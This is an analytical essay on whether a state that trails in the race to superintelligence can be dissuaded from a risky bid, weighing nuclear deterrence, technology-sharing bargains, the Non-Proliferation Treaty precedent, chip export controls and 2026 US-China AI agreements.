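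To escape this threat, the leader would need either a surprise attack that destroyed the laggard's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence. An attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at about the same time, and the laggard could add decoys. It would also involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A defence would have to stop more than missiles, because the laggard could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities or hide them on the seabed. Fearon notes that Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences.

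Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes seriously the contrary possibility that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defences, disables an enemy's command systems and overwhelms anything it can deploy. Fearon objects that no sensible policy is possible if we can credit AI with any power that physics allows. Even racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers. This is a fair criticism of some of the debate, but it does not show that such a weapon is impossible. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He also accepts that a cyberattack might temporarily disable nuclear forces, perhaps for long enough that an attacker could destroy them.

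His argument is most convincing for the first few years after a breakthrough, when the leader would still have to build and deploy whatever its AI had designed. The position ten years later is less certain, particularly if the leader's factories had improved as fast as its ideas.

Nuclear weapons also protect only what a state would risk nuclear war to keep. Fearon expects that the first armies to exploit advanced AI might seize marginal territory, much as Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. Delaney asks whether China would expect "near-total" disempowerment, which he takes to mean either the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of China's status as a great power. Nuclear weapons protect much better against the Party's fall than against the loss of status. Fearon's argument should therefore be more reassuring to a ruler who mainly wants to stay in office than to one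 who wants to lead the world's greatest power. It offers no reassurance to a state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally.

The laggard's belief about its deterrent can decide whether it gambles, so two governments with identical submarines and laboratories could choose differently. In an earlier example, second place was worth 0.40 if the leader never built superintelligence and 0.05 if it did, and the leader had a 60 per cent chance of building it. That made A, the value of holding back, 0.19, so the laggard gambled. Suppose instead that second place behind a superintelligent leader would be worth 0.30 if the laggard's nuclear deterrent still worked. The laggard should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 18 per cent chance that the deterrent would work. If the leader is 90 per cent likely to build superintelligence, the laggard would have to be at least 59 per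 cent sure of its deterrent to hold back.

The same belief makes winning less attractive, since nuclear weapons would protect the other side too. If controlled superintelligence is worth only 0.70 to the laggard, instead of 1, the flip point drops from 0.217 to 0.117. A government that agrees with Fearon therefore has less to fear from defeat and less to gain from gambling. But a government that disagrees may act on its fears even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

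A nuclear deterrent can reassure the laggard despite the commitment problem because it does not depend on the leader keeping its word. The laggard can buy more submarines and decoys itself, and the leader cannot take them back. Fearon concedes that such a build-up would be expensive and might create new dangers. The leader could reduce the need for it by not trying to neutralise the laggard's forces, but the United States is planning a national missile shield, the Golden Dome.

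### Trading technology for restraint

Nuclear weapons may keep the losing state safe, but they don't help its economy. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager examine a bargain that would help it economically. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to make bombs.

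In the model, two states research AI. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, especially if the rival does not have it. At an unknown point, a discovery will produce "transformative AI", which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage and leaves the other with a lasting loss. New technology can also cause accidents that harm both states.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, or the laggard starts researching again, the deal collapses and both states race. The leader benefits because its rival can no longer overtake it. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for the research, and both states face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

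Paying the laggard to hold back can fail because the laggard falls further behind while it is being paid. Suppose it starts a year behind, loses another year for every year it waits, and has no hope of catching up once it is four years behind. From then on, the leader has no reason to pay. In the last year before that point, the laggard should therefore resume its research while it still can. The leader can foresee this and won't pay for that year, so the laggard should resume a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the start. One large payment in advance doesn't solve the problem, since the laggard could keep the money and race anyway. Regular payments can work if discoveries come so slowly that the laggard would have hope of catching up for a long time.

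Sharing technology is a more promising answer to the commitment problem than most concessions, which weaken the state that accepts them. The laggard never falls further behind, so it remains close enough to make the leader regret breaking the deal.

In some cases, a deal to share technology also works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. Suppose that being first to transformative AI is worth 100 and being second is worth 0. Racing reduces each state's payoff by 10, and sharing technology gives the laggard 30 and takes 30 from the leader. The leader gets 70 from the deal, so it prefers to race if the laggard has less than a 20 per cent chance of winning. The laggard gets 30, so it prefers to race if its chance is above 40 per cent. Both prefer the deal only if the laggard's chance is between 20 and 40 per cent. The leader could offer less to a laggard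 that is far behind, but the gap would then grow and the bargain would unravel as payments do.

Stafford and Trager find that the gap needs to be moderate when the rewards of being ahead are high. When everyday discoveries bring little benefit, a distant laggard may give up without any deal. They also find that a deal doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly. A laggard that cheated would be paying for research it could soon get for free, and an accident might expose it. If the laggard cannot tell what the leader has discovered, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule.

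China may be too close behind the United States in AI for such a deal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation.

The bargain has a more serious flaw for a state that dreads the leader's superintelligence. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself, and after that the laggard's threat to race is worthless. The laggard is better off under the deal until then, but it still loses in the end. The bargain would probably work better alongside an agreement that neither side builds superintelligence, because without a final discovery the laggard's threat would last. But the laggard would have to keep laboratories and researchers ready to resume the race, and it could use them to try to build superintelligence in secret.

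Sharing can make a bid more likely. Suppose it raises A from 0.20 to 0.30. If it also raises the laggard's chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent, the flip point is 0.269, which is below A, so the laggard should accept second place. If the chance rises to 15 per cent, the flip point is 0.336, which is above A, so the laggard should still gamble, now with better odds. The leader should therefore share things that help farms, factories and hospitals more than frontier laboratories. Tested industrial software might qualify. However, if Ding is right that adoption depends mostly on ordinary engineers, technology from abroad will solve only part of the problem.

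### Did this work for nuclear weapons?

The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most of the world's countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. The first American and Soviet drafts mainly banned their spread. Other governments, some of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The final text promised them help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of nuclear powers, but today there are only nine.

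Another reason for this, besides the treaty, was that many countries had American or Soviet protection and did not need a bomb. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and it also helped some outside the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme, although joining the treaty made this less likely. The offer of help became more useful after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, when most suppliers began to insist that recipients join nonproliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons concluded in 2020 that the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join.

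This gives the analogy moderate support. Countries accepted a lower status in return for technology and security, and most have kept to the deal. But by 1968 the race to be first was long over. A non-nuclear country was giving up the chance to join a group of five, whereas a laggard in AI might think it was giving up its only chance to escape domination. The bargain can also fail, as it did with North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

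### Do chip controls restrain a laggard or provoke it?

Export controls on advanced chips do roughly the opposite of sharing technology, since they lower both a laggard's chance of building superintelligence and the value of A. Whether they prevent a gamble depends on which effect is larger. The example in the table assumes a 20 per cent risk of losing control and a loss of 0.05 if a bid fails.

| Controls | Chance of success | Laggard bids if A is below | Value of A | Choice |
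|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.425 | 0.45 | Accept second place |
| Leaky | 15% | 0.336 | 0.30 | Bid |
| Tight | 10% | 0.217 | 0.30 | Accept second place |

In this example, leaky controls are the worst choice because they damage the economy enough to give the laggard a motive to gamble but leave it a fair chance of success. Tight controls could also fail if they pushed A below 0.217.

The best argument for controls on chip sales is that once the leader has sold a chip, it cannot ensure that the chip is used in a hospital rather than in a bid for superintelligence. A laggard's promise to use the chips peacefully has its own commitment problem, since the laggard could break it after the sale. Training a frontier model also takes many of the best chips working together, while much everyday AI can run on older or domestic ones, so controls might reduce a laggard's ability to attempt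 superintelligence more than they increase its motive to try. If controls widened the gap, the laggard might also lose hope of catching up and become more willing to settle.

The best argument against controls is that a government short of chips can give its leading laboratories first claim on them and leave ordinary users to go without. Controls would then mainly slow the spread of AI through the economy, and the lagging state would feel poorer and more hemmed in without being much less able to make a bid for superintelligence. The American oil embargo of 1941 gave Japan a similar reason to act while it still could. Controls also encourage a rival to build its own chip industry. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that separate supply chains could make computing power harder to track and give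 states less reason to negotiate. A leading state that imposes controls may therefore be using up leverage it will want later.

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier despite controls that began in 2022, which suggests that the controls have had only a modest effect on their chance of success so far. We can't know how close the laboratories would be without the controls, and American officials are now closing some of the gaps in them. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, though it has allowed some H200 chips under conditions. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount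 of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country.

That limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products and posts. Small firms can therefore keep renting, which should limit the damage to diffusion. But 750 chips are far too few to run an AI assistant for hundreds of millions of people, so large everyday services may suffer along with frontier projects.

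American officials know that controls can provoke China. In ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), President Donald Trump suggests that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Brundage instead proposes making access to chips conditional. A state could buy them as long as it met safety and security standards that auditors could verify, and the leader could stop exports or switch chips off remotely if the state broke those standards. This could make holding back the better choice in the earlier case, where sharing technology raised A to 0.30 and the chance of success to 15 per cent. If the laggard kept the benefits after a failed bid, making the bid would be worth about 0.31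 and the laggard should gamble. If it lost them, so that a failed bid left it with only 0.15, making the bid would be worth about 0.25 and it should hold back.

The laggard would depend on the leader's good faith. A leader able to switch off its rival's chips could threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Knowledge is safer for the laggard because nobody can take it back. A large stockpile of chips without an off-switch would reassure the laggard but alarm the leader.

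The laggard's own leverage may make second place more acceptable. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which many weapons and electric motors need, and its export restrictions in 2025 helped bring about a trade truce with the United States. If China could respond to a cut in chip supplies by restricting rare earths, it would have more reason to trust a supply agreement. This threat works like the threat to resume racing in Stafford and Trager's model, but with less danger to everyone else. It would weaken as the United States found other suppliers.

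### What have governments agreed?

In September 2026 Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost the same except for the name of the talks. China calls them the AI Dialogue. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers that term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are about limiting superintelligence.

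InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report from Greece, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information the two sides would share. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested that it might cover an AI agent that broke into foreign computer systems, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. They did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead, which rules out Stafford and Trager's bargain for now.

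On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described slightly wider plans, saying he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the new dialogue. Neither side has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and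 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

These agreements could prevent some accidents and false alarms, but they barely improve the loser's prospects. Human control over military AI does not protect a weaker state's nuclear deterrent, since a general could approve a disarming strike that an AI had planned. Exchanging test methods might lower the risk of losing control. That is valuable in itself, but it can make a bid more tempting. If the exchange cut that risk from 20 to 10 per cent in the main example, the flip point would rise from 0.217 to 0.30.

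The economic part of the September agreement comes closer to raising A. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes reciprocal tariff cuts worth $30 billion and a two-month extension of the trade truce. InfoCom specifies that the cuts cover $30 billion of goods in each direction and exclude sensitive ones. Thirty billion dollars is about a thousandth of America's annual output, and either government could reverse the cuts within weeks. The new limits on rented chips, which came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, probably matter more to a Chinese official judging what second place in AI would be like.

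Trump's statements also point the other way. The day after the Shenzhen meeting he announced "joint guardrails" with China, but he also repeated his slogan in the form "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). He could easily drop the slogan, but a change of wording that easy would do little to convince a government that already feared the worst.
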